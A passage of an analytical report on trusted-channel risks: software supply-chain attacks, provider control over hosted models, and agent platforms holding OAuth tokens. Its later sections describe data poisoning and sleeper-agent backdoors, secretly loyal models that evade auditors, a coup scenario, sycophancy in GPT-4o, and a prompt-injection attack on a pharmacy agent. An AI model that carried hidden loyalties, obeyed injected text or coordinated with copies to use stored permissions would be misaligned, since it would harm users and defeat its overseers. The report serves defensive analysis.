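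These totals are still "not a victim count", as The Hacker News' *Malicious LiteLLM Releases Tied to Trivy Hack May Have Exposed 2,100+ Organizations* (2026) puts it. A captured file may contain nothing useful. For example, Volkswagen appears in SOCRadar's list with 2,242 captured runs of its build systems but no secrets.

The European Commission, the best-documented victim, received the malicious version of Trivy through normal updates, according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service of the EU's institutions. On March 19, the attackers took a key that could manage other Commission accounts on Amazon's cloud. They used it to create another key and copy data about websites belonging to up to 71 clients of the Commission's hosting service. The Commission's security staff received the first alerts five days later. The attackers altered no websites, and CERT-EU found no sign that they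 had entered the other accounts. They could have used the key to issue commands but, as far as anyone knows, used it mainly for espionage, as Storm-0558 did with Microsoft's key.

Attackers can also use credentials stolen through one channel to break into another. On March 20, TeamPCP released a program that used stolen publishing tokens to add malicious code to other packages on npm, the JavaScript registry. Trend Micro reports that the program infected 28 packages in under a minute. Although the first break-in took skill and patience, the later ones required only the stolen tokens and a program to use them.

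### LiteLLM's second compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM built a new release system and adopted Trusted Publishers, which ties uploads to a project's own release process. FutureSearch had argued that Trusted Publishers would have prevented the attack, because a stolen PyPI token would not have been enough and the attackers would have had to compromise the release process. In October, someone compromised the release process.

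*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to May, when LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company removed the file but never revoked the key. On October 10, an attacker used the key to steal a token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization, and then tokens belonging to two engineers.

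A release normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to publish more often, so one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and another's to approve it. Anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway. As with threshold signing, requiring a second approval adds little protection if an attacker can get both credentials in one break-in.

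The hostile version of LiteLLM went out through the official release system on October 21. PyPI froze it after an hour and 43 minutes. Removing copies from another registry took almost an hour longer, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. No affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach when Martin wrote, five days after the release.

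### Two attacks in November

cPGuard is security software for web-hosting servers. On November 2, 2026, an attacker put fake updates in the storage where customers' servers look for new versions, so this attack came in at the distribution step. According to Zorz (2026), in *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers*, about 2,950 servers installed a fake update over the next 70 minutes or more and ran it with full administrative rights. It copied keys and scrambled passwords, and left a hidden way back in.

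OPSShield, the company behind cPGuard, doesn't yet know how the attacker obtained the key to its update storage. The attack took about ten hours from the first probe to the fake update. OPSShield attributes this speed to AI tools, which is plausible, but its argument is about attackers in general, and it has not shown that this attacker used AI.

Optimizely helps companies test different versions of their web pages. Customers' pages load its code from the internet, so a change takes effect on the next visit without anyone installing an update. (AI companies can change the models on their own servers in much the same way.) Attackers found a flaw in an Optimizely feature that lets customers add their own code. *Hackers hijack Optimizely to deliver malware on 178 popular sites* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the attackers used the flaw for about 16 hours on November 16 to deliver malicious code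 through at least 178 websites, including those of CNN, the BBC and HSBC.

The attackers changed the code during the day. It first redirected cryptocurrency payments, then copied payment card details, then browser cookies and screenshots, and finally tried to infect older iPhones. This was a full seizure because the attackers kept issuing new commands and visitors' browsers kept carrying them out.

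It was a narrow one, however. Browsers normally confine a page's code to that page, so the attackers could read what a visitor typed there but could not run programs on the visitor's laptop unless they could exploit another flaw like those in the older iPhones. They also gained no direct access to the internal systems of HSBC or the BBC.

### How fast a trusted channel works

In the fastest example, which was an accident, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty data file on July 19, 2024. The file was of the kind its software uses to recognize suspicious behavior, and a bug in CrowdStrike's testing tool had let it through. The software couldn't process the file and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and staff had to repair many machines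 by hand.

That is about 109,000 machines a minute, compared with 42 for cPGuard and 440 for the attack on Stryker. CrowdStrike's customers could delay new versions of the program but not these data files, because a warning about a new attack is of little use a week later. The crash shows how fast the channel works. Like Google's outage in 2025, it does not show that a data file could make the machines run an attacker's commands.

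### From reach to control

Headlines usually give the largest available number, and fewer machines remain at each later stage. The table follows the cases from the first stage to the last.

| Case | Received the bad version | Ran it | What is known to have followed | Time until removal or discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Up to 18,000 customers | Not known exactly | Break-ins at about 100 companies and 9 agencies | About 9 months |
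| XZ, 2024 | Mainly users of test versions of Linux | Not known | Nothing | About 5 weeks |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 (accident) | Not known exactly | About 8.5 million machines | Crashes, but no hostile commands | 78 minutes |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Over 119,000 downloads | Perhaps half of the downloads | Theft of keys, but no confirmed further commands | 2 hours 32 minutes |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | About 49,000 downloads | Not known | Tests of stolen cloud credentials | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI |
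| cPGuard, November 2026 | About 2,950 servers | About 2,950 servers | Theft of keys and a hidden way back in | Over 70 minutes |
| Optimizely, November 2026 | Visitors to at least 178 sites | Not known | Several new versions of the hostile code | About 16 hours |

The March attack on LiteLLM has the most detailed figures. Hostile versions accounted for 119,000 downloads, about one in 800 of the package's monthly total. The share was small partly because these versions were available for less than three hours, and partly because only 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations, by PyPI's estimate, take the newest version automatically.

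Many of those 119,000 downloads probably did no harm. FutureSearch analyzed the 46,996 downloads in the first 46 minutes. About 14,500 were of the first version, which was harmless unless someone used the gateway. FutureSearch is confident that the hostile code ran in 23,142 cases, or about half. If the same share held for the whole period, the code ran about 59,000 times. The number of machines would be lower, because one build server can download a package dozens of times in an afternoon.

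The LiteLLM malware also installed a back door that regularly contacted the attackers' server for further instructions. When Trend Micro examined the server, it was sending a signal to do nothing, and the company found no confirmed case of the back door receiving another program. The malware ran perhaps 59,000 times, far fewer than the headline figure of 95 million downloads.

The number of break-ins is also the least reliable figure in such a funnel, because companies may not notice a break-in or may not disclose it. After the March attack, Brett Leatherman of the FBI expected credentials stolen from "likely thousands" of systems to lead to more intrusions and extortion. Few organizations have publicly confirmed any, but this is weak evidence that such incidents were rare.

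The SolarWinds hackers went on to break into fewer than one in a hundred of the customers who received their update, because each break-in took skilled people a lot of time and the hackers wanted secrets from particular agencies. The number of victims, about a hundred, therefore reflects the hackers' priorities and staff more than the number of customers they could have entered. An AI system that could run thousands of copies of itself would have less need to choose among those customers.

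An attacker doesn't need continuing control for some purposes, such as destroying data. The fake cPGuard update ran with full administrative rights, so it could have erased 2,950 servers with a single command. NotPetya did more damage than M.E.Doc's customer list would suggest, because it could spread without the update channel. The funnel is therefore a better guide to how many machines an attacker can keep directing than to how many it can destroy.

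Lasting control also depends on staying unnoticed. The two LiteLLM attacks and the fake cPGuard update lasted less than three hours, but XZ lasted five weeks and SolarWinds nine months. PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", which makes an installer ignore recent releases, for example those less than three days old. This would have kept out all three hostile versions of LiteLLM but would not have helped against SolarWinds, and it can delay urgent security fixes. A cooldown also requires somebody to find the problem before it ends. In March, the problem was found because a plugin installed the new version within minutes and crashed an engineer's laptop.

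## Model providers and changes pushed to every user at once

A company can set its machines to wait three days before installing a new package, but it usually can't delay a change to an AI model that runs on the provider's computers. Once the provider makes the change, it applies to the company's next request.

### Five things a provider can change

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that training produces, so a provider that replaces them replaces the model. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. Routing determines which version of a model answers a request. Filters are separate programs, often small AI models, that block certain requests or answers. The provider also decides who has access.

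| What can change | On the provider's service | With a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The provider can replace them for everyone | They stay the same until the owner of the copy installs others |
| System prompt | The provider can rewrite it without retraining the model | The owner writes it |
| Routing | The provider can send requests to another model | The owner picks the version |
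| Filters | The provider can add, loosen or remove them | The owner decides whether to have any |
| Access | The provider can cut off one customer or all of them | The provider can't take the copy back |

Software developers who buy direct access often write their own system prompts and ask for a particular version, but the provider still runs that version and can retire it.

A downloaded model protects its owner from a hostile provider, but it also doesn't receive the provider's repairs automatically. If the provider discovers a dangerous flaw, it can fix its own service overnight, but downloaded copies keep the flaw until someone replaces them.

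### A model that agreed too much

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. The fault was in the weights, but the system prompt was quicker to change, so OpenAI edited it late that night to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI therefore recognized the problem about three days after the rollout began and had undone it after about five.

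The update combined several changes that had each looked good separately. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. The results of OpenAI's automated tests looked fine, and a small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and launched anyway.

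As with Cloudflare's faulty bot scores, the service kept working but behaved differently, this time for a huge number of people. But nobody was directing the change toward a goal, and it was obvious enough that users complained. A subtler change might have lasted much longer, especially if people enjoyed it, because OpenAI had counted enjoyment in the update's favor during its trial with real users.

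### One edit to Grok's instructions

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The edit directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic, according to an xAI statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*. Grok then gave users answers about "white genocide" in South Africa.

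xAI had a review process for such edits, but whoever made this one got around it. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI promised new checks on its employees' ability to modify the prompt, which suggests that the culprit worked there. The company announced on the evening of May 15 that it had reversed the change, so the repair took less than two days. Neither the hour of discovery nor the hour of the reversal is public.

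This was a small seizure in which a person without authority gave Grok an instruction, and the chatbot followed it in its answers to the public. It required no training run or stolen weights. It was also clumsy, because anyone could read Grok's strange answers. An instruction to favor one drug company's products when a pharmacist asked about alternatives would have been much harder to spot.

xAI had blamed an unauthorized prompt change for an incident in February too, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) recounts. In July, xAI itself changed the instructions so that Grok would assume that viewpoints from the media were biased, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*. That edit was authorized, but users received it in the same way. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts.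 This lets outsiders criticize the official text, though they still have to trust that Grok is running on it.

### Two models withdrawn in one evening

On June 12, 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier. It had no reliable way to check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the suspension the same day. Its other models remained available.

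Nobody had to detect this change, but reversing it took more than 18 days. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait for Anthropic to restore it there, so a second cloud provider would not have helped them.

The government had acted on a report from Amazon researchers, who had gotten around Fable 5's safeguards and made the model identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) counters that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the government had not published its order, which made the dispute hard for outsiders to judge.

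Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless programming requests more often. When it stops a request to Fable 5, the service tells the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. Customers got the filter and the new routing without installing anything. A provider could also reroute requests without telling anyone.

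Anthropic later used the system prompt to tell Claude about the suspension, which had happened after the model's training data ended. The notice, which Willison (2026) quotes, gives the dates and includes instructions for Claude to discuss the controls accurately and without personal opinions. An intruder able to edit that notice could have given users a false account of the events.

This episode was denial rather than seizure, but it shows that a government with authority over a provider can switch off a model worldwide without any hacking skill. Making Anthropic change what the model tells people might have been harder, because Anthropic would have had to train or instruct the model to do that, and its staff could have refused or talked to the press.

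### Behavior hidden in the weights

A backdoor in a model is a hidden behavior that appears only after a trigger, such as a rare phrase. Ordinary tests tend to miss it because the testers don't know the trigger.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training at the time failed to remove this backdoor, which was most persistent in the largest models. Training against prompts that provoked bad behavior taught some models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find. Because the researchers controlled the training, they showed that a backdoor could survive safety training but did not test whether an outsider could plant one.

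Outsiders can try to poison a model by publishing text on the public web, because AI companies train on that text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, such as 0.1%, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each made of a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger and a run of gibberish.

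With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally without it. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect them. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (word fragments), so 250 of them made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If the attack had required poisoning 0.1% of that text, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents.

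The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. For Llama, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 changed the number of poisoned examples needed very little.

These results fall short of demonstrating a seizure. Producing gibberish is a very simple behavior, and more complicated ones may need more documents. Another of the team's backdoors made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text gradually weakened it. The team didn't test whether a backdoor planted in web text would survive the safety training that companies add before release. A model with 13 billion parameters is also small by commercial standards.

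At least one case has occurred outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that in 2025 a security researcher who goes by Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. Users could then get around the model's safety guardrails. But a trigger affects only the conversations that contain it, so an attacker who wants to command other people's copies of a model must also get the trigger into each copy's input.

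In a scenario Banerjee and Aarne set in 2028, an attacker solves this problem by choosing a trigger that is already there. A poisoned coding model adds subtle flaws whenever it recognizes signs of American software. Its maker discovers this nine months later, but withdrawing the model doesn't repair the programs it has written, and nobody can tell which ones are safe.

### Models with a secret loyalty

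*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty as an orientation that someone has deliberately given a model so that it advances a particular person's or organization's interests without the model's users or auditors knowing. This is broader than most backdoors. It ranges from a model that does one fixed thing after a password to one that looks for opportunities in every conversation and uses its own judgment about what would help.

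In the scenario that worries Forethought most, a chief executive replaces the company's researchers with obedient AI systems and tells them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation builds the same loyalty into the one after it without any other human needing to know, and eventually the company's models run military systems that stage a coup.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* sets out three conditions for catastrophic harm. The training must produce the intended loyalty rather than a cruder trait, such as support for dictators in general. The model must conceal that loyalty. It must also have enough capability and access to do something important with it. According to the essay, the danger is likely to begin once AI systems can do AI research on their own, because a loyal model could then pass its loyalty to its successors.

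The loyalty also has to survive later training. If an insider plants it in the ninth month of a year-long training run, the last three months may erase it unless the model actively protects it. Planting it later doesn't remove this risk, because providers keep training their models after release.

Researchers have demonstrated only narrow secret loyalties, in which a model favors someone under specific conditions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained Qwen 2.5 models to behave this way. Under realistic conditions, auditors who could only converse with the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones, and asking the models directly never revealed the loyalty. It remains an open question whether current methods can produce a model that decides for itself when and how to serve the person it is loyal to.

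An attacker inside a provider might not need to poison any data. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) suggests that the easiest method may be to swap a widely used model for one with different weights or a different prompt after auditors have checked the original. Its author suspects that AI companies don't reliably prevent this. If so, the deployment system needs at least as much protection as the training data, and the Grok episode supports that view.

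### Copies and lookalikes

A hospital that uses a second copy of its pharmacy agent to check the first gets some protection against random mistakes but very little against a planted flaw, because both copies share the same weights.

A model from another company should be a better check. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* argues that secret loyalties are probably uncorrelated across companies, because one conspirator is unlikely to get into all of them. But if accidental misalignment is very hard to prevent, every company may fail to prevent it.

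Ordinary mistakes are correlated across models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing wrong answers at random on four-option questions would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies.

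A checker that looks for disagreement would therefore have missed 60% of those shared errors. The figure comes from test questions and models that are now old, and it doesn't measure whether two models would misbehave together. But it is a reason not to count three competing models as three independent safeguards. Buying from several providers helps only to the extent that their models fail differently.

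### Is the vendor itself a security risk?

The Pentagon and Anthropic spent much of 2026 in court over how much risk a provider's influence over its model poses to a customer. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later, the department ordered Claude removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

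On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision two to one. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that a federal judge in California had ruled for Anthropic in August on a separate designation under another law. The judge found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for its speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

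The government's technical premise is sound. A provider that trains a model also shapes what it will refuse to do, and a military unit can't easily identify those refusals by inspecting the weights. An army that depends on the model could discover them in the middle of an operation.

But the premise applies to every provider, including those that accept the Pentagon's terms. A company that signs an "all lawful uses" clause could still have a hostile insider or a poisoned model. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract, which is very different from secretly altering a model. Its lawyer argued in May that the Pentagon could decline to buy Claude instead of using a label normally reserved for companies from adversary countries, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The appeals court held that the Pentagon had "ample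 support" for seeing a risk, a weaker finding than concluding that Anthropic had sabotaged anything or meant to.

A provider's influence over its model can also protect the public from a government customer. Forethought's report on coups recommends that government contracts include terms requiring AI systems to refuse to help with a coup. It describes technically enforced terms as one of the few safeguards that a leader couldn't remove alone. Whether someone wants the government to have full control of the model, or the company to keep some, will depend on whether they are more worried about a rogue company or a rogue president.

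Foreign governments have a worry similar to the Pentagon's, because they have known since June that Washington can cut off a US model in one evening with a letter. Running a copy on a closed network would protect them, or the Pentagon, from sudden changes to the prompt, routing or access. But it would not remove anything already hidden in the weights, and each new version could have something hidden in it too.

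## Agent platforms that hold many users' permissions

A model can only produce answers until someone gives it permission to use their email, files and databases. Agent platforms store these permissions for many users, so anyone who takes control of the stored permissions can act on behalf of all those users.

### After someone clicks "allow"

Most platforms get access through OAuth, a standard that lets people open an account to another program without sharing their password. Suppose a purchasing clerk at the pump manufacturer wants an agent to sort her email.

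1. She clicks "connect email". The agent platform sends her browser to the email service with a request that names the platform and the scope it wants, such as permission to read messages but not send them.
2. The email service checks her password and security key, then shows her what the platform is requesting.
3. She clicks "allow", and the email service sends her browser back to the platform with a code that works once.
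4. The platform exchanges the code for an access token. It often gets a refresh token too, which can obtain new access tokens when the old ones expire.
5. The platform stores the tokens.
6. At 3 a.m. the agent checks for new messages. The platform supplies the token, and the email service lets the agent in.

*Back to the Future*, a talk by Luo, Wang and colleagues at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, calls the stored record a "connection". Each connection ties a token to one user, one agent and one outside service.

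The clerk proves who she is only in the second step. Her security key protects that step, but the token lets the platform work without her afterward, so a thief who copies it doesn't need to log in. Changing her password may not cancel the token. Limiting access tokens to an hour also helps less than it seems to, because a thief with a working refresh token can get a new access token every hour until somebody revokes the refresh token.

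Suppose a company with 500 employees adopts the platform, and each employee connects five services: email, calendar, files, chat and the customer database. The platform then holds 2,500 live permissions for this company. A thief who sent fake login pages to all 500 employees and fooled 5% of them would get into 125 accounts, five for each of 25 employees. A thief who copied the platform's stored permissions would get into all 2,500. If 200 such companies used the platform, that thief would get into 500,000.

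Permissions also pile up. If a fifth of the employees leave each year and nobody cancels their connections, the store gains 500 unused permissions a year.

### Drift, Context.ai and Klue

Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams, owned by Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where businesses keep client records. Intruders had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to a company statement in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They then entered Drift's cloud environment and took its customers' tokens.

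Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) reported for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the intruders used the tokens to export large volumes of Salesforce records from August 8 to 18. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of more than 700 "potentially impacted" organizations, but this is not a count of confirmed victims.

The intruders seem mainly to have wanted more credentials, and they searched the stolen records for passwords and cloud keys. Cloudflare, one of the victims, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its own API tokens, which programs use to give instructions to its systems. It replaced them all and saw no sign of misuse. If people have pasted keys into sales records, permission to read those records can lead to permission to run servers.

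Context.ai offered an office suite whose agents could act in users' other applications. In March 2026, it stopped an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment, informed one customer and shut the environment down. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), it learned only on April 19, partly from the web-hosting company Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

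At least one Vercel employee had signed up for Context.ai with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions, though Vercel itself wasn't a customer. Vercel's settings let that choice apply to the company's Google Workspace. Vercel (2026) reports that the attacker took over the employee's Google account, then the employee's Vercel account, and then reached some customers' environment variables, where programmers often keep database passwords and keys. The attacker read only variables that customers had not marked as "sensitive". Vercel found no tampering with the software packages it publishes for other programmers to install. If the attacker had been able to alter those packages, the permissions granted by one employee could have led to a way to send malicious updates to the packages' users.

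Klue collects information about its customers' competitors and feeds it into their sales software. It stored the same kind of tokens, though it isn't mainly an agent platform. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that on June 11 an attacker used a stolen GitHub token to add code to the service that connects Klue to other companies' software, then collected customers' access and refresh tokens. The investigators could not determine how the attacker had obtained the GitHub token. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) reports that Huntress, a security company that lost data, traced the break-in to a credential that Klue had created for a prototype and then abandoned. As with LiteLLM's master key, nobody had cancelled it.

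The stolen tokens could give access to services including Salesforce, Google Drive, Slack and Zoom. *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, reports that more than a dozen organizations confirmed they were affected. Several of them sell security products. LastPass, which makes a password manager, lost customers' contact details and support case data. Their password vaults were safe because Klue had no connection to them.

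These companies describe data being copied rather than altered, so the attacks were mostly espionage. But the Drift intruders also deleted some of their own query jobs in Salesforce to hide their activity, so their access allowed at least one kind of command beyond copying data. Any further changes they could have made would have depended on the permissions each customer had granted.

### How long the stolen tokens worked

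| Case | First known theft or use | Tokens cancelled | Time available to the thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | August 8, 2025 | August 20 for Salesforce | About 12 days |
| Context.ai | March 2026 | Neither company gives a date | Unknown, but at least 19 days passed before Context.ai recognized the theft |
| Klue | June 11, 2026 | June 12 or 13 | 1 to 2 days |

The Drift intruders also used email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts on August 9. Those tokens may have worked for longer, since Google didn't announce that it had revoked them until August 28. At Context.ai, closing the cloud environment removed the original token store, but that alone would not have cancelled copies of the tokens. Google had issued the token for the Vercel employee's account and would have kept accepting it until somebody revoked it or it expired.

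Klue says it responded on the morning of June 12, while Datadog's *Detecting the Klue supply chain attack in Salesforce instances* (2026) dates the revocation for all customers to June 13. Both may be right, because Datadog also reports that Klue removed access to Salesforce on June 12. Either way, Klue responded quickly, but the attacker still had time to export data in bulk with automated scripts. Extortion emails arrived on June 16.

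Outside companies alerted the platform in two of the three cases. Salesforce warned Klue, and information from Vercel led Context.ai to identify the stolen tokens. The service that accepts a token can detect unusual requests, but the platform may have no sign that a stolen token is being used elsewhere.

Some tokens keep working after the business relationship they were made for has ended. SpyCloud was no longer a Salesloft customer but still lost data in the Drift attack. Trend Micro infers that nobody had deactivated SpyCloud's token.

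### Flaws in the way platforms handle consent

An attacker may not need to break into the token store, because some platforms can be tricked into saving a user's permission under the wrong account. OAuth was designed for programs that keep the tokens they request. Many developers of AI agents now store the tokens with a separate company's "token manager", and the standard doesn't cover how the two should coordinate, so vendors have invented their own methods.

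Luo and colleagues found 16 vulnerabilities across seven token managers, two of them Microsoft's. Five of the vulnerabilities let an attacker start connecting an account and send the link to a victim. If the victim completed the process, the token manager stored the victim's token under the attacker's connection. In nine others, the token manager could confuse one agent or tool with another, so that permission meant for a legitimate one went to a malicious one. The remaining two could send the victim's login code to an address the attacker chose. A year earlier, the team had reported related flaws in 24 platforms for smart homes, voice assistants, office automation and AI plugins.

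One of these flaws was in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a service for building agents. A single click on a link could let an attacker log in to another organization's agent as the person who clicked. Microsoft fixed this flaw, and vendors had fixed half of the 16 by the time of the talk. The attacks generally required a separate click from each victim, so they endangered individual accounts more than a platform's whole store of permissions.

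*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, by Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), looked for similar problems on a larger scale. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is Anthropic's 2024 standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for example a search of a company's customer records. The first version of the standard did not require remote servers to check who was connecting, and a March 2025 revision added OAuth.

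The researchers found 7,973 live MCP servers on the public internet, of which 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. The risk is probably smaller than that share suggests, because most of the open servers they sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one exposed more than 5,000 records with customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

Another 2,428 servers used OAuth. Zhou and colleagues could fully test 119 of them and confirmed 325 flaws, with at least one in each. The most common kind, found in 97% of the tested servers, involved how new programs were registered. For instance, an attacker could register a program that sent a victim's login code to the attacker's address.

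The team tested only servers where new programs could register automatically, so the 119 were not a random sample. It had to leave out 316 servers behind strict company access controls, and those may well be safer. The team also did not carry out attacks that would have touched real users' data, so the study is better evidence that weak checks are common than that account theft through them is common.

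### The confused deputy

Luo and colleagues call the mix-ups between agents and tools "confused deputy" attacks. More generally, a confused deputy is a program misled into using its authority by someone who lacks that authority. An AI agent can be misled this way just by text it reads.

Suppose the hospital pharmacy's agent reads emails from suppliers and can order drugs. One email tells the agent to order 500 boxes of an expensive product. The model receives both the pharmacist's instructions and the email as text, so it may mistake a sentence in the email for a request from the pharmacist. If it follows that instruction, it places the order with the pharmacist's own token. The ordering system accepts the order because the token is valid and has the right scope, so the sender doesn't need to steal the token. Researchers call this attack prompt injection.

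A sender can try the same text on many agents for almost nothing. If it reached the agents of all 500 employees in the earlier example and 2% obeyed, the sender would have misled 10 agents with 50 permissions between them. In practice, the success rate would probably vary widely from one wording to another, because agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which is called a common-mode flaw. One wording might fail on all 500 agents, while another might work on most of them.

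In the three token thefts, the intruders took tokens from the companies that stored them, so an agent that ignored every hostile email would not have prevented the thefts.

### Narrower, shorter and hidden permissions

The simplest remedy is to grant platforms fewer permissions. LastPass's vaults were out of reach because Klue's permissions didn't cover them, while the "Allow All" grant at Vercel gave the attacker a way into an employee's whole Google account. Administrators can also stop employees from connecting new applications to work accounts without approval. But an agent that orders drugs needs permission to do so, and an attacker can misuse that permission by stealing it or by sending the agent a hostile email. Even read-only access can be risky, because the records may contain keys, as Cloudflare's stolen records did.

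Another proposal is to create a token for each task and let it expire when the task ends. Suppose the agents in the 500-person company use each connection for ten minutes a day. On average, only about 17 of the 2,500 permissions would have a live token at any moment, so an attacker who copied the live tokens once would get very little. An attacker who stayed in the system for a day could still collect all 2,500 as the platform used them. Klue's attacker, who had changed a running service, had the kind of access that would make this possible.

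Something also has to issue the new tokens. If the platform can do so while the clerk is asleep, it must hold some lasting permission, which a thief can target instead. Asking her to approve every task would prevent this, but it would remove much of the reason for having an agent, and she might start clicking "allow" without reading.

Companies can make stolen tokens less useful by accepting them only from certain internet addresses. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* reports that the Drift intruders tried a stolen token on Okta, an identity company, and failed because Okta had restricted the addresses from which the token would work. Okta also used Gainsight, another business application from which intruders stole tokens in late 2025, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that Okta escaped that attack too. CyberScoop explains that many companies skip this control because they have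 to set it up by hand with every supplier. The control also can't stop an intruder who sends commands from the platform's own servers, since those come from an approved address.

The strongest protection for the token itself is a token manager that never releases it to the agent. In one of the designs Luo and colleagues describe, the agent has only a non-secret connection number and a key that identifies it to the token manager. The agent sends its request to the token manager, which adds the token and forwards the request. A hijacked agent can't leak a token it never receives, and the owner can cut the agent off in one place.

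Even when a vault holds the token, the agent can still use it, and so can anyone who obtains the agent's key and a connection number. DigiNotar kept its signing keys inside a hardware module, but an intruder still made the module sign false certificates. A vault doesn't prevent prompt injection either, because the misleading text causes the real agent to make the request.

A misaligned model would have even less need to steal anything. If the same model ran the agents at all 200 companies, its copies could already use 500,000 permissions through the vault, all with valid credentials. Each copy would normally access only one user's connections, so the copies would have to act alike or coordinate to exploit their combined access. Of these remedies, narrow scopes would help most, because they limit what an agent can do even when its request is genuine.

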